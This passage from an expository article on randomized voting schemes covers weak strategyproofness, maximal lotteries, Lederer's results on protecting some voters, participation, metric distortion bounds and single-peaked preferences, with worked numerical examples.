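The proof that all score-based schemes are weakly strategyproof compares the total score before and after a lie. Suppose the lie changes the lottery and, for simplicity, all scores are positive and finite. The voter can turn the true ballot into the false one by swapping adjacent alternatives, with no pair swapped more than once.

If the total rises, the voter's favourite gets a lower probability. The voter already ranks it first, so its score cannot rise, and the scheme divides that score by a larger total. This happens in the five-voter example, where the total goes from 9 to 13.

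If a false ballot lowers the total, the voter's last choice becomes more likely to win, because the false ballot can only move that choice up and the scheme divides its score by a smaller total. For example, suppose b has three first places and c has two, and one of b's supporters ranks b, a, c. If this voter claims to like a best, the total falls from 13 to 9, and c's chance of winning rises from 4/13 to 4/9.

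If the total stays the same, let x be the highest alternative on the voter's true ballot whose score changes. The favourite's score can never rise along the way, so if it ends where it began, it was constant throughout. By balancedness, the same argument then applies in turn to each of the other alternatives above x. The score of x can rise only when x moves past an alternative the voter prefers to it. Those alternatives' scores never change, so by balancedness x's score doesn't change in these swaps either. So x's score must have fallen, and the chance of getting x or something better has fallen with it.

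In all three cases, a voter who cares enough about the right group of alternatives loses by lying. The full proof also covers zero and infinite scores. For instance, if the winner is certain both before and after the lie, the voter never prefers the new winner to the old one.

### What the new schemes can do

Procaccia found that strongly strategyproof schemes approximate familiar voting rules badly. Score-based schemes, however, can come as close as we like to plurality or to Copeland's rule. For example, if a leads b by 51 votes to 49, random dictatorship picks a 51% of the time. A scheme that picks each alternative with probability proportional to the hundredth power of its vote count picks a about 98% of the time.

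The weaker ban also allows a much better guarantee for Condorcet winners. A strongly strategyproof scheme can guarantee them at most a 2/m chance of winning, but the last scheme in the first table above always elects them. That scheme is also almost ex post efficient when it raises the Copeland scores to a high power. If x Pareto-dominates y, then x beats y and does at least as well as y against every other alternative, so x's Copeland score is at least one point higher. With ten alternatives, the highest possible score is 9, so y scores at most 8 and x's score is at least 9/8 times y's. Raising the scores to the 40th power brings the probability of y below 1%.

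Some weakly strategyproof schemes are not score-based. One is the omninomination rule, an even-chance scheme that chooses with equal probability among all alternatives that at least one voter ranks first. It is also ex post efficient and fair to voters and alternatives, but it conflicts with balancedness. If a's only supporter switches to b, which already has other supporters, a drops out, but b needs no new score to stay in.

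Brandt and Lederer show that a scheme using only first choices is weakly strategyproof if and only if, whenever a voter changes the lottery by naming a different favourite, their true favourite loses probability. The condition is necessary because the scheme ignores how voters rank the other alternatives. If a lie changed the lottery without lowering the true favourite's probability, a voter with the same favourite who ranked the other alternatives that gained probability above those that lost it would benefit under every utility function consistent with that ranking.

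If the scheme must also be anonymous, neutral and even-chance, only variants of the omninomination rule remain. A variant may elect an alternative with certainty once the share of voters ranking it first reaches some threshold above half, and it may draw uniformly from all alternatives when too many different ones are ranked first. The least random variant elects any alternative that a majority ranks first and otherwise applies the omninomination rule.

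### Efficiency and majority winners together

So weak strategyproofness is compatible with ex post efficiency and, separately, with Condorcet-consistency. Nobody has found a scheme that combines all three for every number of voters and alternatives, and Brandt and Lederer proved that two common kinds of scheme cannot do so.

With at least five alternatives and an odd number of voters, at least five, no even-chance scheme has all three properties. For five voters, the proof comes down to these two profiles, which differ only in voter 3's ballot:

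| Voter | True ranking | Ballot after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, e, d, c, a | same |
| 2 | a, b, c, e, d | same |
| 3 | e, d, c, a, b | d, a, e, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a, e, d | same |
| 5 | e, d, a, b, c | same |

If voter 3 is honest, everyone prefers e to d, so d cannot win. After the lie, everyone prefers b to c, so c cannot win. Most of the proof shows that, in each case, the other four alternatives must each have a 1/4 chance of winning. Brandt and Lederer first prove that such a scheme can give probability 1 only to a Condorcet winner and can never split the probability evenly between exactly two alternatives. The lie therefore replaces a 1/4 chance of c with a 1/4 chance of d, which voter 3 prefers whatever their utilities are.

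The limits on the number of voters and alternatives are exact. With four voters or fewer, the organizers can elect the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise use the omninomination rule. A slightly more complicated scheme works for up to four alternatives. For larger electorates with an even number of voters, the proof needs the extra assumption that only a Condorcet winner can win with certainty.

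The other result concerns pairwise schemes, which depend only on the size of the majority between each pair of alternatives. Most Condorcet-consistent rules are pairwise. With at least five alternatives, no neutral pairwise scheme that works for electorates of every size is both weakly strategyproof and ex post efficient, even if it is not required to select Condorcet winners. In the proof, a voter can again replace one alternative in an even lottery with one they prefer. Suppose three voters rank a, b, e, c, d; b, c, e, a, d; and e, c, a, b, d. The conditions require an even lottery on a, b and e. If the second voter reports b, c, a, e, d, the conditions require an even lottery on a, b and c instead, which this voter prefers because they rank c above e.

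The powers of the Copeland score are pairwise, so raising the power can make their inefficiency tiny but can never remove it.

Brandt and Lederer conjecture that no scheme is weakly strategyproof, ex post efficient and Condorcet-consistent for strict preferences. If true, the conjecture would unify several earlier results, including one for voters who compare two lotteries by which is more likely to give the better outcome. A proof is likely to be difficult because some schemes come arbitrarily close to satisfying all three conditions. The conjecture appears to be still open, since no title on Lederer's publication list or on Brandt's list at TUM, both updated in 2026, indicates a proof or a counterexample.

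### Protecting only some voters

Under weak strategyproofness, every voter may still have some lie that helps them, because the utility function under which a lie doesn't help can differ from one lie to the next. Lederer instead fixes a set U of utility functions in advance and requires that no voter whose utility function is in U can gain by lying. If U contains every utility function, this is strong strategyproofness. If U contains at least one for each ranking, the requirement still implies weak strategyproofness, because a lie that helps under every utility function consistent with a voter's ranking also helps under those in U.

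Lederer argues that designers can often leave out some utility functions, because voters are unlikely to value very different alternatives almost equally. The approach also shows which voters would lie under a given scheme, whereas the older definitions only classify the whole scheme as strategyproof or not.

He uses it to look for schemes that leave less to chance than random dictatorship. A scheme is k-unanimous if it chooses an alternative with certainty whenever all but at most k voters rank that alternative first. Ordinary unanimity is the case k = 0. k must be less than half the number of voters, since otherwise two alternatives could qualify.

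Benoît's 2002 result implies that, with at least three alternatives, no strongly strategyproof scheme is k-unanimous for any k above zero. This also follows from the random dictatorship theorem. A k-unanimous scheme is unanimous, so if it were also strongly strategyproof it would have to be a random dictatorship, and at least one voter would have positive weight. If that voter alone disagrees with everyone else, the others' favourite is not certain to win.

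Lederer modifies random dictatorship in two ways:

- The k-random dictatorship elects an alternative for certain if at least n − k of the n voters rank it first. Otherwise it draws a ballot as usual.
- OMNI* is the variant of the omninomination rule that uses the least chance. It elects a majority's favourite for certain and otherwise draws evenly from all the alternatives that someone ranks first.

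Write u(1) for a voter's utility from their favourite, u(2) for their second choice, and so on down to u(m). The k-random dictatorship protects exactly the voters with

u(1) − u(2) ≥ k(u(2) − u(m)).

The condition comes from a voter who can complete a large majority. Suppose that, of the other voters, n − k − 1 want this voter's second choice and k want this voter's last choice. By joining the large group, the voter gets the second choice for certain, giving up a 1/n chance of the favourite to avoid a k/n chance of the last choice. With 100 voters and k = 10, the voter gives up a 1% chance of the best outcome to avoid a 10% chance of the worst. If the favourite is worth 1 and the last choice 0, any voter who values their second choice above 1/11 gains by joining.

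OMNI* protects voters with

u(1) − u(2) ≥ (u(2) − u(3)) + (u(2) − u(4)) + … + (u(2) − u(m)),

and no others if there are at least as many voters as alternatives. In other words, the second choice must be worth no more than a uniform draw from all the alternatives. In our five-voter election, the fifth voter can give b a majority, which makes it win for certain instead of with probability 1/3. This pays if u(b) is above 1/2. Under the 2-random dictatorship, the same lie pays if u(b) is above 1/3.

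Lederer shows that a better design could not protect many more voters if it is rank-based, meaning that it uses only how often each alternative appears in each position on the ballots. The table covers an election with five alternatives and a voter who values their second to fifth choices at 3, 2, 1 and 0. It shows how much the voter must value their favourite to have no incentive to misreport their preferences.

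| k | k-random dictatorship | OMNI* | Least value any k-unanimous rank-based scheme could require |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 9 |

The following scheme closes the gap at k = 2. With five voters, it uses random dictatorship if their first choices include at least four different alternatives, and OMNI* otherwise. With more than five voters, it draws five at random and applies the same rule to them.

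Schemes that are not rank-based can prevent manipulation by other kinds of voters. With three alternatives and four voters, Lederer used a computer to find a 1-unanimous scheme that prevents manipulation by voters who value their second choice between 1/3 and 2/3. No 1-unanimous rank-based scheme can do this for voters who value it above 1/2. The new scheme uses probabilities such as 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, depending on where voters rank the leading alternative. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederer saw little value in extending such technical constructions.

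None of this helps to choose the compromise in the example with 1,000 voters and 1,001 alternatives, where everyone ranks the same alternative second. One could require a scheme to choose an alternative for certain when every voter ranks it first or second and not too many voters rank any other alternative first. Lederer shows that, with enough voters, no ex post efficient rank-based scheme can meet this requirement while protecting even one utility function for each ranking.

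### Condorcet winners need evenly spaced utilities

Condorcet-consistency is also incompatible with this weaker ban once there are four alternatives. This is true even if U contains only one utility function and the versions of it obtained by renaming the alternatives, so that all voters with the same ranking have the same utilities. Lederer proves that, whichever function is chosen, every Condorcet-consistent scheme lets some voter with utilities in U gain by misreporting if there are at least four alternatives and at least five voters (his proof does not cover electorates of six or eight).

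To see why, scale utilities so that the favourite is worth 1 and the last choice 0. Suppose three voters rank x, y, …, z; y, z, …, x; and z, x, …, y, where the dots stand for the other alternatives. Each voter can make their second choice the Condorcet winner by swapping their top two, so the lottery from honest votes must be worth at least u(2) to each of them. Averaged over the three voters, x, y and z are each worth (1 + u(2))/3, and any other alternative is worth less than u(2). So the average can reach u(2) only if u(2) is at most 1/2.

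A similar argument with five voters concerns the second-to-last choice, with utility v. Lederer constructs three elections. In each, a different voter's second-to-last choice is the Condorcet winner, and that voter can lie to reach the same fourth profile. To deter all three lies, the lottery at the fourth profile must be worth at most v to each of these voters. Averaged over the three voters, each of the three Condorcet winners is worth (1 + v)/3, and any other alternative is worth more than v. So the lottery's average value can be as low as v only if v is at least 1/2.

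With four or more alternatives, the second choice is worth more than the second-to-last, so every voter has u(2) > 1/2 or v < 1/2. A voter with u(2) > 1/2 wants to turn a lottery into a sure win for the second choice, and a voter with v < 1/2 wants to turn a sure win for the second-to-last choice into a lottery. The Condorcet rule is still weakly strategyproof, because each of these lies would hurt some voter with the same ranking but different utilities.

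With three alternatives, the second choice is also the second-to-last, and both conditions hold if it is worth exactly 1/2. The Condorcet rule is strategyproof for these voters, who value a uniform draw exactly as much as their second choice. For an odd number of voters, it is the only Condorcet-consistent scheme with this property. Richard Potthoff had already suggested the rule for three-alternative elections in 1970. But a voter who values the middle alternative at even 0.51 may have a reason to lie.

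### Voters who barely have a favourite

Both modified random dictatorships protect voters with a clear favourite. If voters are nearly indifferent between their top two, ex post efficient schemes can hardly do better than random dictatorship, which gives an alternative with ℓ first places out of n a probability of ℓ/n. Lederer proves that if at least three voters choose among at least three alternatives and

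u(1) − u(2) ≤ (ε/2)(u(2) − u(3)),

then no ex post efficient scheme that protects these voters can guarantee such an alternative ℓ/n + ε, for any ℓ from 1 to n − 1. Suppose the gap between a voter's first and second choices is 2% of the gap between the second and third. Then ε is 0.04, and an alternative that 90 out of 100 voters rank first cannot be guaranteed a probability of 94%.

The proof measures a group's power by the probability that its shared favourite gets when everyone else agrees on a different alternative. Two non-overlapping groups together have at least the sum of their separate powers, minus a small error that shrinks as the top two utilities get closer. A similar inequality holds for the voters shared by two overlapping groups. Under random dictatorship, each voter has power 1/n, and a group's power is exactly the sum of its members' powers.

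A sharper result holds for 1-unanimity. No ex post efficient scheme can be both 1-unanimous and strategyproof for voters for whom u(1) − u(2) is at most (u(2) − u(3))/(n − 2). This strengthens Benoît's theorem for ex post efficient schemes, because one utility function for each ranking is enough to cause the conflict. Lederer thinks the added efficiency assumption is mild, since strategyproofness and 1-unanimity already imply enough efficiency for the proof in Benoît's setting. But in a large electorate, the condition covers only voters who are nearly indifferent between their top two choices. With 1,002 voters, the gap between the first and second choices must be at most a thousandth of the gap between the second and third.

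Lederer concludes that a scheme can be decisive and strategyproof only if voters strongly prefer their favourites to the other alternatives. This is a reasonable assumption when the alternatives are very different, but near-indifference is hard to rule out when two candidates have almost the same programme.

Even the random dictatorship theorem does not require strategyproofness for every utility function. Arunava Sen showed in 2011 that it holds if three types of voter cannot gain by misreporting their preferences, namely those with a very large drop in utility after their first, second or third choice. According to Lederer, the first two types are enough. These are voters who care almost only about their favourite, and voters who find their top two about equally good and everything else far worse.

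## What does a majority-based lottery gain and lose?

Maximal lotteries always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one, whereas random dictatorship can give that candidate no chance. However, voters can sometimes gain by lying under maximal lotteries, which they never can under random dictatorship. The French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied them in depth in 1984. According to Aziz and colleagues, economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have rediscovered them since.

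### A game played with majority margins

The margin of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. In a game based on these margins, two players each name an alternative without knowing the other's choice. The player whose alternative is preferred by more voters collects the margin. Always naming the same alternative is often a mistake, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the players may randomize.

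A maximal lottery is a way of randomizing that never loses on average, whatever the opponent names. If g(x, y) is the margin of x over y, then p is maximal if

Σₓ p(x)g(x, y) ≥ 0 for every alternative y.

Such a lottery always exists. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, a player who has to announce a lottery in advance can guarantee as much as a player who sees the opponent's lottery before choosing. The player who chooses after seeing the opponent's lottery can always break even by copying it, so some lottery must also at least break even when announced in advance.

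Suppose nine voters have these rankings:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | a, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a |
| 3 | c, a, b |

Here a beats b by 5 votes to 4, b beats c by 6 to 3, and c beats a by 7 to 2, so the margins are 1, 3 and 5. The maximal lottery picks a with probability 3/9, b with 5/9 and c with 1/9. It breaks even against every alternative:

| Opponent names | Average margin of the lottery |
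|---|---|
| a | 5/9 × (−1) + 1/9 × 5 = 0 |
| b | 3/9 × 1 + 1/9 × (−3) = 0 |
| c | 3/9 × (−5) + 5/9 × 3 = 0 |

When three alternatives form a cycle, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here b has the highest probability because a, the only alternative that beats it, loses heavily to c.

With strict preferences, there is exactly one maximal lottery if the number of voters is odd, but there may be more if it is even. For instance, if two voters disagree about two alternatives, every lottery over them is maximal. Linear programming finds a maximal lottery quickly, whereas the exact probabilities of random serial dictatorship are hard to compute.

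### What the lottery gains

A Condorcet winner has a positive margin over every other alternative, so a player who names it beats any lottery that sometimes picks something else. The only maximal lottery is therefore the one that always elects the Condorcet winner. The randomized Copeland rule elects it with probability only 2/m, which is the best guarantee among strongly strategyproof schemes.

Maximal lotteries are also ex ante efficient, even when ballots contain ties. To prove this, Aziz and colleagues suppose that some lottery p stochastically dominates a maximal lottery q, weakly for every voter and strictly for at least one. If we draw one outcome from each lottery, every voter is at least as likely to prefer p's outcome to q's as the reverse, and at least one voter is strictly more likely to. The expected margin of p over q, summed over all voters, is therefore positive, so q cannot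 be maximal.

Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig proved in 2016 that the rule that returns all maximal lotteries is the only one with these three properties:

- It is Condorcet-consistent.
- If two separate electorates both choose a lottery, they also choose it when they vote together.
- Adding a near-copy of an alternative, which every voter ranks right next to the original, does not change the chances of the others.

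The second property holds because margins add up. A lottery that breaks even in each electorate also breaks even in the combined one.

### What the lottery loses

Maximal lotteries are ex post efficient but are not random dictatorships, so they cannot be strongly strategyproof. They are not even weakly strategyproof, as Aziz and colleagues show with five voters:

| Voter | True ranking | Ballot after the lie |
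|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, c, b | a, b, c |
| 2 | a, b, c | same |
| 3 and 4 | b, c, a | same |
| 5 | c, a, b | same |

If everyone is honest, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 3 votes to 2, so each alternative has probability 1/3. Voter 1's lie increases b's margin over c from 1 to 3, which changes the probabilities of a, b and c to 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The chance of a rises from 1/3 to 3/5, and the chance of a or c rises from 2/3 to 4/5, so the lie raises voter 1's expected utility whatever voter 1's exact utilities are.

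The lie moves b up on the ballot, but b's probability falls from 1/3 to 1/5. The extra support for b against c mainly helps a, because c is the only alternative that beats a.

Maximal lotteries also guarantee nothing to minorities. They randomize only to deal with majority cycles and ties, so, like majority rule, they give b no chance in the earlier example where 51 voters want a and 49 want b. An alternative that loses all its pairwise contests never wins, even if 49% of the voters rank it first. If the probabilities are read as shares of airtime or money, these voters get nothing.

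### Lies that cannot help

Some lies never pay under maximal lotteries. Aziz and colleagues describe one kind using a cautious way of comparing lotteries, based on the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which tells people to ignore whatever two options have in common. A voter prefers p to q in this sense if:

- each lottery can pick something that the other cannot,
- any alternatives that both can pick have the same probability in each, and
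- the alternatives that only p can pick are better than the shared ones and than those that only q can pick, and the shared ones are better than those that only q can pick.

For example, a voter who ranks a, b, c prefers a coin toss between a and b to a coin toss between b and c.

A strict maximal lottery is a maximal lottery that gives positive probability to every alternative that any maximal lottery can pick. Aziz and colleagues prove that under strict maximal lotteries, no voter or group of voters can gain in the sure-thing sense by lying.

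In the simplest case, a voter lies to replace a certain winner x with another certain winner y that they prefer. For x to be certain under a strict maximal lottery, it must beat y outright. The voter already ranks y above x, so no false ballot can reduce x's margin over y. Many familiar rules, including the Borda count and plurality with a runoff, allow this type of lie even with random tie-breaking. But the sure-thing condition does not rule out the lie in the five-voter example, where all three alternatives can win before and after the lie.

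The lottery offers further protection against lying when a Condorcet winner exists. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) states that, under strict preferences, if honest voting elects a Condorcet winner x, a voter who lies is never more likely to get an outcome they prefer to x than one they like less than x.

Before the lie, x leads every other alternative by at least one vote. The liar's honest ballot already counts against x in contests with alternatives the liar prefers to x, so lying cannot reduce those leads. Lying can reduce x's lead over an alternative the liar likes less than x by two votes, which at worst turns a lead of one into a deficit of one. The new lottery must still have an expected margin of at least zero against x, so it must give the alternatives the liar likes less than x at least as much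 probability as those the liar likes more.

A similar argument applies when a voter's lie turns a lottery into a certain win for some alternative y. The honest lottery must have been at least as likely to give that voter an outcome they prefer to y as one they like less.

This protection depends on comparing the chances of better and worse outcomes without considering how much better or worse they are. In the earlier three-voter election, c is the Condorcet winner, but the first voter, who ranks a, c, b, can create a majority cycle by lying. Each alternative then wins with probability 1/3, so the voter is as likely to get a as b. But if a is worth 1 to the voter and b is worth 0, the lie raises the voter's expected utility whenever c is worth less than 1/2.

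### Choosing the lottery that is more likely to win

Suppose one outcome is drawn from lottery p and another, independently, from lottery q. A voter with pairwise-comparison preferences prefers p to q exactly when the outcome from p is more likely to be the better of the two than the worse. Brandt and colleagues interpret this as minimizing the chance of later regretting the choice.

The cycles that this test can produce arise once there are four alternatives. Brandt gives the example of a voter who ranks a, b, c, d and compares three lotteries:

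| Lottery | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| q | 2/5 | 0 | 0 | 3/5 |
| r | 0 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |

The voter prefers p to q because c is better than q's outcome with probability 3/5. They prefer q to r because q gives the better outcome with probability 2/5 and r with probability only 9/25. But they also prefer r to p, because r yields b with probability 3/5.

Despite the cycles, these preferences avoid an impossibility that Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 for combining individual rankings into a group ranking. Arrow required that the group prefer x to y whenever everyone does, and that its comparison of x and y depend only on how each person compares those two. With at least three alternatives, only dictatorships meet both conditions. Later work reached similar conclusions for voters who compare lotteries by expected utility.

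Brandl and Brandt proved in 2020 that pairwise comparison avoids the impossibility. They considered at least five alternatives and a broad class of preferences over lotteries that includes all expected-utility preferences. If a sufficiently rich set of these preferences allows an anonymous and efficient method that satisfies a version of Arrow's independence condition, every preference in the set must be a pairwise-comparison preference. Only one method then meets these conditions, and under it the group prefers lottery p to lottery q if a randomly drawn voter is more likely to prefer p's outcome to q's than the reverse. Maximal lotteries are those that no other lottery beats in this sense.

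The theorem is a strong argument for maximal lotteries only if pairwise comparison is a reasonable way to choose. Pairwise comparison ignores how much better or worse the outcomes are. Under it, a voter would prefer a lottery with a 51% chance of a and a 49% chance of c to getting b for certain, even if b were almost as good as a and c were a disaster. But Brandt points out that real people systematically violate the assumptions behind expected utility.

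### When is it worth turning up?

A scheme satisfies participation if no voter would do better by abstaining. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with at least four alternatives and 25 voters, no deterministic Condorcet-consistent rule has this property. Later work lowered the number of voters to 12.

Maximal lotteries are Condorcet-consistent and satisfy participation if voters have pairwise-comparison preferences, as Brandl and co-authors showed in 2019. Let p be the maximal lottery without some voter and q the maximal lottery with them. q's expected margin over p is at most zero without the voter and at least zero with them. The difference is the new voter's own contribution, so this voter must be at least as likely to prefer q's outcome to p's as the reverse.

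Voters with ordinary expected utilities can still end up worse off by voting. If a tenth voter who ranks a, b, c joins our nine-voter example, the margins change from 1, 3 and 5 to 2, 4 and 4.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tenth voter | 33.3% | 55.6% | 11.1% |
| With the tenth voter | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Under pairwise comparison the two lotteries tie, because each gives the better outcome with probability 14/45. But the new ballot also raises the chance of the voter's last choice. If a is worth 1 and c is worth 0 to the voter, they would have done better by not voting whenever b is worth more than 3/7.

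Random dictatorship satisfies a stronger property, strict participation, under which voting makes a voter strictly better off whenever any improvement is possible. Maximal lotteries fail this property because one extra ballot often cannot change the Condorcet winner.

### Three impossibility theorems

Brandt and colleagues asked whether any scheme could keep the advantages of maximal lotteries and also give voters better incentives. For voters with pairwise-comparison preferences and strict rankings, they proved three theorems:

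- With at least four alternatives and an odd number of voters, at least five, no Condorcet-consistent scheme is strategyproof.
- With at least four alternatives and at least three voters, but not four or six, no anonymous and neutral scheme is both efficient and strategyproof.
- With at least four alternatives, no anonymous and neutral scheme for electorates of every size satisfies both efficiency and strict participation.

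Here, a voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can lie to get a lottery they prefer under pairwise comparison. This condition is weaker than strong strategyproofness and stronger than weak strategyproofness. A lottery is efficient if no other lottery is at least as good for everyone and better for someone under the same comparison. This condition is more demanding than ex ante efficiency.

Random dictatorship is strategyproof in this sense but not efficient. Suppose three voters rank a, b, c, one ranks b, a, c and one ranks c, a, b. Random dictatorship picks a with probability 3/5 and the others with probability 1/5 each. The first three voters prefer getting a for certain. The other two are indifferent, because a draw from the lottery is as likely to be better than a as worse.

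The proof of the first theorem uses two elections that differ in only one ballot. Comparing each with nearby elections that have a Condorcet winner shows that the scheme must pick each of three alternatives with probability 1/3. The voter whose ballot differs can then lie to replace one of the three with an alternative they like better.

Every step of this proof uses either weak strategyproofness or the protection against lies that involve a candidate winning with certainty. With strict preferences, the Condorcet rule satisfies weak strategyproofness, and maximal lotteries protect against those lies. A Condorcet-consistent rule can therefore satisfy either condition, but not both.

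The third theorem has a short proof, which starts with ten voters. Six rank a first, and each of them puts b, c and d in a different one of the six possible orders. The other four voters' rankings are b, a, c, d; b, a, d, c; c, a, b, d; and c, a, d, b.

By symmetry, *b* and *c* must have the same probability. Getting *a* for certain is at least as good for every voter as any other lottery that gives *b* and *c* equal probability, and better for the six who rank *a* first. Efficiency therefore requires *a* to win for certain.

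Suppose an eleventh voter joins and ranks d, a, b, c. Strict participation requires that this voter benefit from joining, so d must become more likely than b and c together. If a twelfth voter then joins and ranks d, a, c, b, the alternatives b, c and d become symmetric, and efficiency again requires choosing a with certainty. But the twelfth voter was better off before joining, when d was more likely than b and c together, which contradicts participation.

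With three alternatives, some schemes avoid each conflict. The Condorcet rule, with an adjustment for majority ties, is efficient and strategyproof under pairwise comparison. It is still open whether the first theorem holds for every even number of voters, and Brandt and colleagues conjecture that the second holds without neutrality.

### The price of honesty

Metric distortion measures how much worse a scheme's outcome can be for society because the scheme uses only rankings. Suppose voters and alternatives are points in some space, and each voter ranks the alternatives from nearest to farthest. An alternative's social cost is its average distance from the voters. A scheme's distortion is the highest ratio of the winner's expected social cost to the lowest social cost of any alternative, over all elections and all distances that fit the ballots.

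*Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) illustrates this with two voters who rank a and b in opposite orders, where a and b are one unit apart. If the first voter stands at a and the second halfway between a and b, the voters' average distance is 1/4 to a and 3/4 to b. If the first stands halfway and the second at b, these distances are reversed. Whichever alternative a deterministic rule picks, its average distance may be three times the other's. A coin toss gives an expected average distance of 1/2 in both cases, twice the minimum. Deterministic rules therefore have distortion of at least 3, and randomized schemes at least 2.

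Elliot Anshelevich and John Postl showed in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* (2015) that uniform random dictatorship with n voters has distortion exactly 3 − 2/n. To see how the distortion comes close to 3, suppose 99 voters stand at a and one stands halfway between a and b and ranks b first. Random dictatorship picks b one time in a hundred, but the voters' total distance to b is 199 times their total distance to a, so the expected total distance is 2.98 times the minimum.

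With at least three alternatives, no strongly strategyproof scheme has lower distortion than random dictatorship with equal weights. If every voter stands at x, the total distance to x is zero, so a scheme that gives any chance to an alternative somewhere else has infinite distortion. A scheme with finite distortion must therefore be unanimous, and the only unanimous, strongly strategyproof schemes are random dictatorships. Equal weights are best among these because randomly shuffling the voters' names equalizes any set of weights without raising the distortion. *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules* (2019) gives a lower bound of 3 on the distortion of any truthful randomized rule in the limit of large electorates.

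Used alone, maximal lotteries also have distortion 3, and they come close to it when a large minority has no effect on the outcome. Suppose a and b are a distance of 1 apart, the 51 voters who prefer a stand halfway between them, and the other 49 stand at b. The maximal lottery picks a, whose average distance from the voters is 0.745, although b's is only 0.255. The ratio is 2.92, compared with 1.98 for random dictatorship. In the example with 99 voters at a, the maximal lottery picks a, while random dictatorship does badly.

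A maximal lottery does limit how bad a single draw can be. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that every alternative the lottery can pick has a social cost less than 8.124 times the minimum. Random dictatorship has no such limit and can pick, for example, the alternative whose social cost was 199 times the minimum.

Because maximal lotteries and schemes based on first choices do badly in different elections, researchers tried mixing them. Moses Charikar and three co-authors first brought the distortion below 3, to at most 2.753, in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023). In August 2026, Frank (*An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*) and Ye (*Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion*) independently found a simpler mixture with distortion exactly 5/2.

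Their scheme uses either a maximal lottery or a veto lottery, each with probability 1/2. In the veto lottery, each alternative starts with a score equal to its share of first places. All voters then steadily lower the score of their least favourite alternative among those with positive scores, until all scores reach zero. An alternative's probability is proportional to its average score during this process. Ye proves that changing the weights of the two lotteries, or the weights given to different moments of the veto process, cannot lower the distortion further.

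This mixture isn't even weakly strategyproof. In the earlier five-voter example, the same lie raises voter 1's chance of getting a from 36.7% to 50%, and of getting a or c from 63.3% to 65%.

The best current bound on distortion, 2.1248, comes from a generalization of maximal lotteries rather than a mixture. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, change the game so that one player draws several alternatives from a lottery and the other names a single one. A randomly drawn voter then picks their favourite among all of them. With one draw this gives a maximal lottery, and as the number of draws grows it approaches random dictatorship. Two draws lower the distortion to 7/3. The rule that achieves 2.1248 replaces the number of draws with a carefully chosen function. The main ideas in its analysis came from the AI models GPT-5.6 Sol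 and GPT-6 Astra.

*Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) still lists 2.1248 as the best bound in November 2026. No scheme that uses only rankings can have a distortion below 2.1126. Requiring strong strategyproofness therefore raises the best possible distortion in large electorates from between 2.1126 and 2.1248 to almost 3.

The worst-case ratio can be lower if everyone knows where the alternatives are, because this limits the rankings voters can have. Feldman, Fiat and Golomb (2015) studied this case in *On Voting and Facility Location*. If all voters and alternatives lie on a line, drawing one ballot at random, with higher probabilities for voters near the middle, is strongly strategyproof and has a worst-case ratio of 2. No strongly strategyproof scheme does better on a line, even if voters report their exact positions. In the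 plane, they showed that no strongly strategyproof scheme that uses rankings can guarantee a ratio below 7/3, while random dictatorship guarantees 3.

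## Do restricted preferences remove the conflict?

If the alternatives lie on a line and everyone prefers nearer ones, many rankings cannot occur. With three bus stops a, b and c in that order along a road, nobody who wants a short walk ranks b last. Gibbard's and Hylland's theorems assume that voters may submit any ranking. Lederer kept all the rankings and limited the utilities behind them, but most work on this escape route limits the rankings themselves. (Ballots that only separate acceptable from unacceptable alternatives are another such limit, which a later section covers.)

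### The median on a line

The economist Duncan Black introduced the best-known restriction, single-peaked preferences, in 1948. The alternatives have a fixed order, and a voter's ranking is single-peaked if, on each side of the favourite, alternatives get worse the farther they are from it. The voter may rank alternatives on opposite sides of the favourite in any way relative to each other. With m alternatives, 2^(m−1) strict rankings are single-peaked, so with five alternatives, 16 of the 120 are.

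Suppose five flatmates must agree on a thermostat setting from 17 to 21 degrees.

| Flatmate | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17, 18, 19, 20, 21 |
| 2 | 18, 17, 19, 20, 21 |
| 3 | 19, 20, 18, 21, 17 |
| 4 and 5 | 21, 20, 19, 18, 17 |

Their favourites, in order, are 17, 18, 19, 21 and 21, and the median rule picks the middle one, 19. This is also the Condorcet winner, because flatmates 3, 4 and 5 prefer it to anything colder, and flatmates 1, 2 and 3 prefer it to anything warmer. The same argument works for any odd number of voters.

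Nobody can gain by lying when the median is used. Flatmate 4 would like a warmer room, but naming any setting of 19 or higher leaves the median at 19, and naming a lower one reduces it to 18. If the flatmates used the average instead, the result would be 19.2, and flatmate 3 could bring it to exactly 19, their favourite, by asking for 18.

The median is always some voter's favourite, so any other lottery would lower that voter's expected utility. The rule, which is deterministic, is therefore cardinally efficient as well as anonymous and strongly strategyproof. Hylland's theorem rules out this combination when all rankings are possible.

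The organizers must fix the order of the alternatives in advance because, as *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) points out, a false ballot could change an order inferred from the ballots. With a fixed order, choosing the lowest of the voters' favourites, or the second lowest, is also strategyproof. Hervé Moulin characterized the strategyproof deterministic rules in 1980. The anonymous ones include rules that add some fixed ballots, called phantom voters, before taking the median.

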